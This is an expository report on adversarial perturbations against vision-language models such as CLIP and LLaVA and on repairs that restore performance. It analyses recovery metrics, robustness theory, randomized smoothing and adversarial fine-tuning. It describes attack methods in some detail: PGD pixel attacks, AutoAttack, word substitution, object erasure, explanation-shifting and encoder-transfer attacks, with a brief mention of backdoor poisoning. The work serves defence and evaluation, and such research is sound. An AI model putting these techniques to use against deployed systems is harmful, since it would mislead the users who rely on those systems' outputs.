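# Restoring the clean performance of vision-language models after adversarial perturbation

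## Vision-language models, the attacks on them, and how recovery is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits a picture. Others write text about a picture, such as a description or the answer to a question. Both kinds can fail when someone deliberately alters the input, which researchers call an adversarial perturbation. A change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice, or one replaced word in a question, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers have proposed many repairs. Some retrain part of the model on attacked images, some clean the image before the model processes it, and some add helpful text to the question. How much lost performance a repair restores, and how much it reduces performance on ordinary inputs, depends a good deal on what is measured.

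### How the models process an image

Much of this research concerns CLIP or larger models that contain it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, networks that each turn an input into a vector (a list of numbers). For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the true pairs, so that the two vectors in each pair point in nearly the same direction, and lowers it for the N² − N false pairings.

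The trained model can then sort images into classes on which nobody trained it, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description of each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP picks the description whose vector lies closest to the image's. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, write the rule out as

$$p(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\tau \cdot \cos(z_v, z_{t,i}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\tau \cdot \cos(z_v, z_{t,j}))}$$

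Here $x$ is the image, $z_v$ its vector, $z_{t,i}$ the vector of the i-th class description, and K the number of classes. The formula is a softmax, in which the exponentials make every score positive and the division makes the scores add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the probabilities separate, but it does not affect which class is most probable, because that depends only on which cosine is largest. Radford and colleagues capped this factor at 100 during training. At the cap, a lead of 0.03 in cosine similarity makes one class about twenty times as probable as another (e³ ≈ 20). To change the prediction, an attacker only has to turn the image vector far enough that some wrong description is slightly closer to it than the right one.

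CLIP outputs only scores, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected its image encoder to a language model, Vicuna, to generate sentences. They named the result LLaVA. The encoder produces features $Z_v$ for regions of the image, and a trained matrix $W$ converts them into $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, vectors of the same size as those that represent words in Vicuna. Vicuna processes these vectors as extra "words" alongside the question and generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A later version, LLaVA-1.5, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024).

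Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, first $W$ alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then $W$ and the language model together on instruction data. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout, so LLaVA uses the public CLIP encoder unchanged, and all visual information reaches the language model through it. A perturbation that distorts CLIP's features therefore also distorts the language model's visual input. For the same reason, a developer can try to protect LLaVA by repairing the encoder without changing the language model.

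In visual question answering with natural language explanations (VQA-NLE), a model answers a question about an image and justifies the answer in words. In older systems, one model answered the question and a separate language model then wrote the justification. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) argued in *NLX-GPT* that this disconnects the explanation from the process that produced the answer. Their model pairs a frozen CLIP encoder with a smaller version of GPT-2, which writes the answer and explanation as a single string. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) gives the string's format as "the answer is [answer] because [explanation]".

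Sammani and colleagues regard the explanation as internal to the model's reasoning because the model generates it in the same string as the answer. The training objective gives that claim only weak support. It raises the probability of each word in a human-written answer and explanation, given the words before it, but has no term that measures whether the stated reason had anything to do with the answer. Some of the attacks below show that an answer and its explanation can fail to match.

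### The attacks and the attackers

The most studied attack changes pixels within a fixed limit, the perturbation budget ε. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 4. Formally, the attacker may replace the original image $x$ with any image $z$ that satisfies $\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the left side is the largest change to any single value. A very small budget is enough against an undefended model. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) lists results for one CLIP model whose accuracy, at a budget of 1/255, falls from 87.4% to 1.0% on a set of pet photographs and from 83.9% to 0.7% on a set of food photographs.

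To find a harmful perturbation, attackers usually run projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard test. It repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\right)$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly the model with weights $\theta$ performs on the image when the correct label is $y$. Its gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The attacker moves each value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ then returns any value outside the budget to the budget's edge. Several runs from random starting points make the search more thorough.

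PGD is still a search, so it can miss adversarial examples that exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow and makes the model look more robust than it is. The paper proposes AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD that set their own step size, an older gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. These classifiers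 were not VLMs, but attacked accuracy (most papers call it robust accuracy) depends on the attack for VLMs too. It is the share of test images for which a particular attack found no perturbation that makes the model answer wrongly, so a better attack can only lower it.

Attackers can also alter the question. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) replaces words one at a time, starting with the most important, until the target model errs. The substitutes come from a masked language model, a network trained to fill in blanks. In *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this method against models that explain their answers, and kept only rewritten questions with a sentence-encoder similarity to the original of at least 0.8. In one example, the photograph shows people gathered in costume. When "Is this at an event?" is changed to "Is this at an invitational?", the model answers no,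 because "there are no people in the picture."

That example also shows a weakness of the method, which is that changing a word can change what the question means. An invitational is a specific kind of event, so "no" may be a fair answer to the new question, although the explanation contradicts the photograph either way. The problem is common. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on text classifiers and found that 96% to 99% of the attacks analysed changed the meaning. If the right answer has changed too, a repair that brings back the old answer is not useful.

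Yeh and colleagues also edit the picture by erasing an object that appears in the human explanation but not in the question or answer, then filling the gap with plausible background. After they removed a dog from a photograph of a pond, the model's answer to "Is this the ocean?" changed from no to yes. This edit has no pixel budget, so the values inside the erased region may change by any amount.

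Finally, an attacker can corrupt a model's explanation without changing its answer, so accuracy alone does not reveal the damage. X-Shift, the attack in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), perturbs an image so that the heatmap of regions behind a CLIP prediction moves to where the attacker chooses, while the prediction stays the same. Written explanations can fail in the same way. Yeh and colleagues erased a man in modern clothes from a colour photograph and asked whether the photo was old. The model still correctly answered no, but its reason was now that "it is in black and white."

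All these attacks assume some knowledge of the target. In the standard terms, used in *A Survey of Recent Advances in Adversarial Attack and Defense* (Hossain, Perla and colleagues, 2025), a white-box attacker has the architecture and weights, and so can compute the gradients that PGD needs. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Partial knowledge is more useful when the target has a frozen encoder. According to *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an attacker can compute a perturbation on a public vision encoder alone and use it against systems that contain the same encoder, which takes much less compute than attacking the whole model.

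A model's accuracy under attack depends heavily on the attacker. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its accuracy was 46% against their strongest white-box attacker, which had access to its weights, and 64% against weaker attackers without that access. When a repair is used, the attacker may or may not know about it. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

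### What "recovery" can mean

Papers use "restoring" or "recovering" performance to mean several different things. The most common is producing the right output on an attacked input. For example, the repaired system still answers "cat" when given a perturbed photograph of a cat. The attack changes the input but not the model's weights, so the original model would still label the clean photograph as well as before.

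Recovery can also mean regaining clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked inputs) after a defence has reduced it. Adversarial fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on attacked images, makes CLIP harder to fool but worse at its ordinary work, even if no one ever attacks it. Nie and colleagues call this compromise inevitable but propose a method meant to avoid most of it.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead adds doctored examples to the training data, for instance so that the trained model misreads any image with a certain patch in it (a backdoor). This damages the model's weights, so removing the damage repairs the model itself. A perturbed input doesn't change the weights, so work on cleaning poisoned models is poor evidence about recovery from perturbed inputs.

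Yeh and colleagues defend their VQA-NLE models by adding background knowledge to each question and fine-tuning the models on the extended input "until their accuracy returns to its original level." Because they fine-tune on the ordinary training sets, this phrase most likely describes when they stopped training rather than full recovery from the attack. The repaired model's performance on attacked questions is a separate measurement.

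### Four measurements and two derived quantities

Four accuracies keep these meanings apart, provided that they come from the same test set and the same threat model.

| | Clean input | Attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | A0 | A1 |
| Repaired model | A3 | A2 |

Two quantities follow from them:

recovered share = (A2 − A1) / (A0 − A1)

clean cost = A0 − A3

The recovered share is the fraction of the accuracy lost to the attack that the repair restores. It is 0 if the repair has no effect and 1 if it returns attacked accuracy to the original clean level. The clean-accuracy drop is how much accuracy the repair loses on unattacked inputs, in percentage points. Both measures are calculated for this report from accuracies published in the papers.

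An invented example shows why one needs both the recovered share and the drop in clean accuracy. Suppose a model scores A0 = 90% on clean images and A1 = 10% under attack. After a repair, it scores A2 = 66% under attack and A3 = 70% on clean images. The recovered share is (66 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.7, so it would be true to say that the repair recovers 70% of the lost accuracy. But clean accuracy drops by 90 − 70 = 20 points, which triples the error rate on clean images from 10% to 30%.

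Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If one image in a hundred is attacked, the original model is right on about 89% of all images and the repaired model on about 70%. With these invented figures, the repaired model is right more often only when attacked images make up more than 20 / (20 + 56), or about 26%, of the total. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad, which favors the original model, because an attacker will pick the errors that do the most harm.

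The two quantities constrain each other in the common case where researchers compute the perturbations against the repaired model itself. An attacker with a pixel budget can leave any image unchanged, so an image that the repaired model already gets wrong counts as a successful attack. A2 therefore cannot exceed A3, and the clean cost cannot exceed A0 − A2, which is 24 points in the example. If the recovered share is close to 1, the clean cost can only be small. These limits may not hold if the researchers compute the perturbations on the original model and replay them against the repaired one. Replayed perturbations also tend to make the repair look more effective than it is, because they exploit weaknesses that the repair may have moved rather than removed.

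The recovered share is unreliable when the attack does little damage. If accuracy falls only from 75% to 72%, a repair that raises it to 74% has a recovered share of two thirds, but the gain is only two points, which may be chance on a small test set. The recovered share can also mislead when a repair supplies extra information. Helpful text added to a question can improve answers to both attacked and unattacked questions, so A2 rises even though the attack does as much harm as before. A gap between A3 and A2 about as wide as the original gap between A0 and A1 is a sign of this.

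## What theory says about whether recovery is possible

A repair can use only the information about the scene that survives the attack, because its output depends on the attacked image and question and on fixed components such as trained weights. If two scenes with different right answers to the same question lead to the same attacked image, every repair treats them alike and cannot answer correctly for both.

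An attacker who can change each colour value by at most ε can rarely turn two images into the same third image, because the two must not differ by more than 2ε in any colour value. At ε = 4/255, that limit is 8 steps out of 255, and photographs of different animals are almost never that close. Exceptions are more common in visual question answering. If the lettering on a sign is only a few steps brighter than its background, the attack can erase it, and the image then no longer contains the answer to "What is written on the sign?"

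Erasing an object is different because no pixel budget limits the edit. After Yeh and colleagues' edit, a photograph of a pond with a dog erased could match, in every pixel, a photograph of a pond that never had one. No repair could then determine from the input alone that there was a dog. Some other questions may still be answerable. For example, a better model could use a visible muddy bank to rule out the ocean. Background knowledge about ponds might help with that question, but it cannot reveal what was erased from this particular photograph.

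### Whether clean and attacked accuracy can both be high

Even when the evidence survives, a model that learns to rely on it may do worse on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case where this loss is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and one strong feature that equals y with probability p, say 95%. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1. With η = 3/√d, one weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all d is centered three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that uses only this average is right more than 99% of the time.

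Now let an attacker move every feature by ε = 2η. The mean of the weak features goes from ηy to −ηy, so their average points to the wrong label as reliably as it used to point to the right one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has attacked accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A model with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

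The bound follows from the same argument about evidence. An attacked example of class +1 usually looks exactly like an unattacked example of class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong, so a classifier that labels the attacked example correctly mislabels the unattacked one. These matching examples make up 95% of the attacked examples in class +1 but only 5% of the unattacked examples in class −1, a ratio of 19 to 1. Attacked accuracy can therefore be at most 19 times the clean error.

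The theorem rules out complete recovery in this example, but near-complete recovery is still possible. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both clean and attacked inputs. If the original model scored 99% on clean inputs and 1% on attacked ones, this classifier recovers 94 of the 98 points lost to the attack, a share of 0.96, but its clean accuracy is 4 points lower.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

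$$\mathcal{R}_{rob} = \mathcal{R}_{nat} + \mathcal{R}_{bdy}$$

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where a permitted perturbation can flip the label. For a repaired model, the boundary error equals A3 − A2 if the attack finds every harmful perturbation. Real attacks miss some, so the measured gap is a lower limit on the boundary error.

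The equation holds for every classifier and does not by itself imply a trade-off, since both terms can be zero. Whether they can be small together depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which they cannot: points spread evenly along a line, with labels that alternate in strips of width ε. The most accurate classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can flip every one of its answers. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time, and no attack makes it worse. Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose a point between such extremes by minimising

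$$\mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi(f(X)Y) + \max_{X' \in \mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} \phi(f(X)f(X')/\lambda)\Big\}$$

The sign of the score f(X) is the predicted label, and φ is a penalty that grows as its argument falls. The first term therefore penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises any label change within the budget. In the strip example, a very large λ leads to the accurate classifier, and a λ near zero leads to the constant one.

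Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image data do not look like either construction. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and they measure distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In Restricted ImageNet, which has a subset of the classes in the photo collection ImageNet, the closest training images with different labels are 0.180 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Test images are at least 0.224 from any training image of another class. Both distances are much more than twice the usual attack budget of 0.005, or even a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016).

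If data are r-separated, meaning that examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier provably exists that labels every example correctly, even after any perturbation smaller than r. It picks the class nearest to the input. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the label cannot change. This result does not apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues because the classes there overlap, since the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones can take any value.

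The proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, whereas the measurements come from finite datasets. It also gives no training procedure. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to training methods that generalise poorly. To support this, they added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to TRADES on CIFAR-10. At one setting, accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, while clean accuracy went from 84.5% to 84.7%. The original network was therefore not at a hard limit, where accuracy under attack could rise only if clean accuracy fell. The experiment doesn't show how far away that limit is, and 52.3% is still far below the 100% that is possible in theory.

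These results apply only partly to CLIP. The error equation holds for any zero-shot task with a fixed list of classes, where a boundary lies wherever two class descriptions tie for the highest cosine similarity with the image. Pixel distances between labelled images do not depend on the model, so Yang and colleagues' measurements on Restricted ImageNet remain valid when CLIP is the classifier. But CLIP users can write any class descriptions, including overlapping ones such as "a dog" and "a pet", and overlapping classes are not separated. The nearest-class classifier also needs examples of every class, which zero-shot classification does not use. The proof shows that a suitable function of the pixels exists, but not that adjusting CLIP can produce it. If the frozen encoder gives two well-separated images nearly the same vector, a repair that acts only on the vector cannot reliably distinguish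 them.

CLIP evidently relies on something like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example, since perturbations of at most 1/255 are enough to ruin its accuracy. This doesn't show that high accuracy requires such features.

### Recovery by adding noise

A more direct promise of recovery comes from randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed for image classifiers. The method makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. Suppose the top label has probability at least $p_1$ and every other label at most $p_2$. Then the same label wins for any perturbation whose L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared changes) is below

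$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. The proof for two classes uses the worst-case classifier with these probabilities, which has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. A perturbation of norm ‖δ‖ moves the image ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer to that boundary, and the label stays the same as long as more than half of the noisy copies remain on the original side. The theorem holds regardless of how the classifier works internally.

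Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, use this result to support DiffCAP, their method for cleaning an image with a diffusion model before a VLM processes it. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise step by step. Before it can do so, a forward process mixes the attacked image with noise:

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x_{adv} + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds\right)$$

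The time t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise), and the schedule β(t) increases linearly from $\beta_{min}$ to $\beta_{max}$. In their Theorem 1, once t passes a minimum, a zero-shot classifier gives the noisy attacked image the same label, $k_1$, as the noisy clean image.

The derivation is short. The attacked image is the clean image x plus a perturbation $\epsilon_{adv}$. Dividing x(t) by √α(t) gives x + $\epsilon_{adv}$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation

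$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha(t)}{\alpha(t)}}$$

Fu and colleagues assume that this rescaling does not affect the label. The smoothing theorem, applied around the clean image, then guarantees $k_1$ whenever the perturbation's norm is below R. Solving for the time gives

$$M = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{2\|\epsilon_{adv}\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}\right)^2\right), \qquad t_{min} = \frac{\sqrt{\beta_{min}^2 + 2\Delta M}-\beta_{min}}{\Delta}$$

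where Δ is the total rise of the schedule, from $\beta_{min}$ to $\beta_{max}$.

### The theorem with realistic numbers

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes each of them by the full 4/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1. Fu and colleagues use a schedule from 0.1 to 20 in their experiments. The table applies their formulas to this attack, with $p_2 = 1 - p_1$.

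| Probability of the top label, $p_1$ | Noise needed, σ | M | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24 | 6.36 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 3.16 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 2.6 | 2.06 | 0.45 |
| 0.999 | 2.0 | 1.59 | 0.39 |

At $p_1$ = 0.9, the noise on a typical value is nearly five times the whole range from black to white. Noise this large is needed even though the attack changes each value by only 0.016, because all the attack's changes can push the classifier in the same direction. Along that direction, the attack covers a distance of 6.1, whereas random noise of standard deviation σ spreads by only σ.

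The theorem also assumes $\beta_{min}$ ≥ M, which fails here because $\beta_{min}$ is 0.1 and M is 3.16. This flaw is minor because the proof uses the condition only to ensure that the minimum time is no later than 1. For that, it is enough that M does not exceed the schedule's total, (0.1 + 20)/2 = 10.05.

The premise is a much bigger problem because, as written, it requires $k_1$ to be the most probable label of the noisy clean image at every time from 0 to 1. At t = 1, CLIP would have to label the image correctly through noise about 152 times the brightness range. The proof needs the premise at only one time, where it applies the smoothing theorem, but the noise at that time is still 4.7 times the brightness range.

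The results of Cohen and colleagues suggest how demanding that is. They trained classifiers on noisy ImageNet photographs, because a network that has never processed such images can't be expected to label them correctly. The smoothed classifier correctly labeled 67% of unattacked images with noise of 0.25, and 44% with noise of 1.00. At the higher noise level, they could guarantee a correct label against perturbations of norm 3.0 for only 12% of images. The attack considered here has twice that norm, and defending against it requires almost five times the noise. Standard CLIP training adds no such noise.

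Some information survives. Averaging over blocks of 32×32 pixels cuts noise of 4.7 to about 0.15, but it also reduces the picture to a 7×7 grid. That grid could be enough to tell a beach from a forest, but hardly enough to tell two breeds of dog apart. Cohen and colleagues make the related point that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise before their content disappears.

Another kind of noise would not remove the difficulty. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a noise distribution protects all possible classifiers against attacks that change each pixel value by at most ε, its variance on 99% of the values must grow at least in proportion to dε², where d is the number of values. The square root of dε² is ε√d, the same 6.1 as above. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing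 for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) supports this with a proof that, when the noise on each value is independent, Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice as d grows.

### Why less noise may still work

In practice the noise is far weaker. Fu and colleagues cite t = 0.075 as the time used by DiffPure, an earlier purification method, and DiffCAP typically stops sooner. For attacks stronger than 4/255 they set a minimum t of only 0.04. At t = 0.075 the equivalent noise is about 0.26. With $p_1$ = 0.9 the theorem then covers perturbations up to a norm of 0.33, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.2/255. For the theorem to cover the full attack at this noise level, CLIP would have to mislabel fewer than one in 10¹²⁴ noisy copies. If the diffusion model works with values from −1 to 1, as many do, these figures overstate the guarantee, because the same noise is half as large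 relative to the picture.

DiffCAP nevertheless restores much of the lost performance in its authors' experiments, which the theorem does not explain. One likely reason is that the guarantee has to hold for the worst-case classifier and every perturbation of a given norm, and CLIP may not be that classifier. A perturbation that PGD fitted closely to the undefended model may also stop working when a little random noise is added. That alone would not make the defence secure, because an attacker who accounts for the noise could look for a perturbation that survives it.

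The denoising step probably also helps. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as a practical way to avoid training a classifier from scratch on noisy images. The smoothing theorem places no conditions on the classifier, so a denoiser followed by CLIP can be treated as a single classifier. CLIP then receives roughly natural-looking images, so $p_1$ may be much higher. However, Fu and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the label of the noisy image before denoising. They write that one "can expect" the diffusion model to restore the clean image afterwards, but they do not prove it. Adding more noise would not be a safe substitute, since they observe that deeper diffusion risks losing information along with the attack.

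The theorem also applies to the most probable label over many draws of noise, while DiffCAP adds noise to an image in a single run. At the minimum time, the worst-case classifier gives the attacked image the right label in only half the draws.

### Which label comes back

Fu and colleagues remark that an attacked image with enough added noise will eventually be "classified correctly", but their theorem is weaker. It guarantees only the label $k_1$ that the classifier most often assigns to the noisy clean image, which need not be the true label. If CLIP misclassifies a clean photograph of a wolf as a husky and keeps doing so under noise, the theorem guarantees "husky" for the attacked image. When the premise applies at only a single time, a classifier that labels every heavily noisy image "television static" also satisfies it almost perfectly, and the theorem then guarantees that label for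 the attacked image.

Fu and colleagues offer two extensions for models that write text. First, a prompt can turn LLaVA into a classifier by asking it to choose from a numbered list, but the premise must then hold for LLaVA's choices under noise. Second, they prove, under a smoothness assumption on the image encoder, that the most the image's vector can change from one noise step to the next shrinks as t grows. DiffCAP stops adding noise when the vector stabilizes. But the vector can also stabilize because noise has overwhelmed the picture, and the proof does not bound its distance from the clean image's vector. Fu and colleagues call the recovery region a "necessary condition" for robust generation, so reaching it does not guarantee a correct caption. A correct explanation is even harder to guarantee, because a model can return to its original answer and give a different reason for it.

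## Experiments that retrain the image encoder on attacked images

The theorems don't rule out recovery for CLIP, but they don't provide a method for achieving it. The repair that researchers have tested most is adversarial fine-tuning of the image encoder, which takes far less compute than training CLIP from scratch. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) estimate that their version uses about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training.

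### The objective and one training step

Nie and colleagues give the common form of the objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes the loss. The developer's task is the outer minimization, choosing encoder weights θ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it.

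The settings in Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, are typical. Each training step starts with a batch of 128 ImageNet photographs. While the weights stay fixed, PGD attacks each image for ten rounds, with steps of 1/255 and a budget of 4/255. The training program then computes the loss on the attacked images, takes the gradient with respect to the image encoder's weights instead of the pixels, and adjusts those weights slightly to lower the loss. The text encoder keeps its original weights. Two passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images take about 20,000 steps, each needing eleven gradient computations instead of the one in ordinary training.

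The developers compute new perturbations for the next batch by attacking the updated encoder. If they computed all perturbations once, against the original CLIP, the encoder could learn to resist those but remain vulnerable to others.

### What each method trains the encoder to match

The methods differ mainly in the loss, which defines what the vector of an attacked image ought to be close to. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the text of the correct class. With φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder, z for the attacked image and $t_k$ for the description of class k, its loss is

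$$\mathcal{L}_{TeCoA} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

Lowering the loss turns the image's vector towards "A photo of a goldfish" and away from the other ImageNet descriptions. The survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) credits TeCoA with observing that standard adversarial training ruins zero-shot classification because it breaks the match between images and text.

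Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. First, it protects the match between images and text only for ImageNet's class descriptions, so the vectors of images from other classes can become badly distorted. Second, it trains with cosine similarity, which depends only on a vector's direction, so training may change the vectors' lengths arbitrarily. This doesn't harm classification, but it can disrupt LLaVA, whose language model receives features that haven't been normalized to a fixed length.

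Their own method, FARE, uses no text or labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and trains the new one to give the attacked image the vector that the original gave the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FARE} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{Org}(x)\|_2^2$$

This protects clean images too. The attacker can leave the image unchanged, so if the worst distance is small, the clean image's distance is too. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that an image-text cosine can change by at most twice the distance between the old and new vectors, divided by the length of the longer one.

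That bound is useful only when the new vector is very close to the old one. If the right class has a comfortable lead of 0.03 in cosine similarity, guaranteeing that the lead survives means neither cosine can change by more than 0.015, so the distance between the two vectors can be at most 0.75% of the old vector's length. The theorem explains why FARE should do less damage than TeCoA, but experiments are needed to measure how much damage remains. FARE also copies the original encoder's mistakes, so a perfectly trained FARE encoder would mislabel the same clean images as CLIP and would still mislabel them under attack.

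Most later methods add to one of these two losses or combine them. PMG-AFT keeps a class-label objective. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), it also matches the probabilities that the pretrained model assigns to the classes. AdvFLYP matches both features and predictions, and trains on image-text pairs from the web instead of a labelled dataset. Sim-CLIP, like FARE, uses no labels, but it processes the clean and attacked images side by side and trains the encoder to increase the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors.

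TGA-ZSR, from *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), adds a constraint based on a map of how strongly each region of the image matches the class text. According to *AGFT* (2026), TGA-ZSR adds two modules to training. An attention refinement module brings the map of the attacked image back towards the original encoder's map of the clean one, and a constraint module keeps the maps of clean images close to those of the original encoder.

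Waseda and colleagues changed the text. They measured what the attacks used in training actually do to an image's vector. Before an attack, the average cosine similarity is 0.285 to the class label and 0.313 to a detailed caption. TeCoA's attack lowers the first to 0.120 but the second only to 0.203, so much of what the caption describes survives, and the encoder gets little practice in defending it. Their method, QT-AFT, has a vision-language model describe every ImageNet picture in about 50 words, and adds a caption term to FARE's loss:

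$$\mathcal{L}_{QT} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\|\phi(z_i)-\phi_{Org}(x_i)\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \log\frac{\exp(\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_j))/\tau)}\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is the caption of image i, the other captions in the batch serve as wrong answers, and λ is 10. PGD maximises the same sum, and its attacks lower the caption similarity to 0.091.

The captions help modestly. With a mid-sized CLIP encoder (ViT-B/16) and AutoAttack at 4/255, QT-AFT averaged 51.6% accuracy on clean images and 25.8% on attacked images across 16 datasets, compared with 50.3% and 22.4% for FARE. When Waseda and colleagues replaced the captions with class labels, the averages were 49.7% and 23.3%. On the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT was still more accurate than FARE on clean images (57.2% against 54.5%) but slightly less accurate under attack (24.7% against 25.5%).

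In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked pictures of six animal classes using the single template "A photo of a {label}". Every attack lowered the picture's similarity to the template, but only 64.8% lowered its similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model. Their method, SAFT, therefore attacks the average similarity to several descriptions of each class. A foundation model writes candidate descriptions, and a filter keeps the five closest to the class name in CLIP's text space, which should remove those with invented details, such as a dog with wings.

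SAFT uses TGA-ZSR's loss in the main experiments, so comparing the two isolates what the descriptions contribute. Attacked accuracy on 15 unseen datasets rose from 31.5% to 35.4% under plain PGD at a budget of 1/255, but the gain shrank to 1.2 points under AutoAttack. SAFT's reported ten-point lead over FARE on the larger encoder is hard to rely on, because its attacked and clean accuracy there match to two decimal places on three datasets, which would be very unlikely under a real attack.

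*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) combined FARE's term with a term that uses human-written captions. Wang and colleagues call their method, DAFT, the first to use captions this way, but QT-AFT did so a year earlier. The caption term is a triplet loss, which is zero once the attacked image's cosine similarity to its own caption exceeds its similarity to the most similar wrong caption in the batch by 0.2. The choice of wrong caption is critical. When Wang and colleagues used the least similar one, the encoder met the requirement almost without changing, and its accuracy on attacked images was 0.2%.

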